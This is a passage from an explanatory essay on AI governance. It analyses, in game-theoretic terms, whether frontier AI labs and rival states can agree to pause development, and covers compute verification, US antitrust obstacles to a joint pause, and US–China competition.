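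He thinks inspectors could monitor computing power, because advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain. Research on better algorithms is much harder to detect, and it lets any hidden chips do more each year. Suppose a secret project kept a tenth of the computing power needed to match the frontier when the agreement began. If algorithms became twice as efficient each year, the project would reach that frontier in a little over three years. A pact that began as a stag hunt with good verification could become one with poor verification, even if nobody had cheated at first.

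Carlsmith also distinguishes halting progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe ("green-lighting"). An international body would find it hard to approve new systems without seeing each country's algorithms, which countries will be reluctant to share. But a pact that can only halt progress is worth less to its members, because R includes the benefits they expect from safe AI. He also worries that international restraint could concentrate power or help authoritarian governments. Leaders who share those worries may prefer the race to mutual restraint.

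### Competition law

A company may lawfully slow down alone, but an agreement with its rivals to do so may be illegal. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the problem under American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn an agreement to limit output without considering the reasons for it, and a joint pause looks much like one.

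Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damages. Felstead argues that the commitments, verification and penalties for cheating that make a pause hold would also help prove that the companies had an illegal agreement.

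In a stag hunt, the legal cost of taking part in a joint pause could remove the equilibrium the companies want. With the earlier payoffs of 6 for mutual restraint and 5 for racing alone, an expected cost of more than 1 would make racing the better choice. Companies that avoid talking to each other also lose the simplest way to build trust. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, pairs that couldn't communicate hardly ever reached the best outcome.

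In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the call for a slowdown was an illegal agreement (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to each company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for the waiver Amodei wanted. If the court treats public statements of support as an agreement, even a conditional pause like Irving's could be risky once rivals start to match it.

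The companies have found little official support for an exemption. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission questioned their sincerity in September (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month the Trump administration dismissed their request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption in November, but many wanted the agencies to explain what the law allows. The agencies were already revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

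Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for more modest steps, since Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For a full pause, Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at set levels of capability, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Such a law would also provide the enforcement needed for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

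### Rival states and protected leaders

No such law can bind another country. David Sacks argued in August 2026 that an American regulator would handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). He treats racing as China's dominant action. If he is right, the United States needs a penalty that China would feel, such as sanctions, export controls or threatened sabotage, any of which could provoke retaliation. If China's payoffs are instead those of a stag hunt, such threats may convince it that the United States intends to race.

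*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a gentler measure: the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries, which would give them less reason to attack its AI projects first. This would raise a rival's payoff for restraining alone (S). In the earlier stag hunt, raising S from 1 to 1.5 would lower the trust threshold from 50 to 33 percent. But once the United States has gained a decisive lead, its promise is hardest to believe and also matters most.

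The domestic obstacle is that restraint may protect the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". A laggard gains less than the leader from a joint slowdown, so stopping the laggard from cheating may require a larger penalty.

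Exempting small companies would protect competition, but an exempt company could keep racing until it caught up. A rule that applies to any model above a set level of capability, whoever builds it, would avoid much of this problem. Newcomers could grow freely until their models became dangerous enough to fall under the rule.
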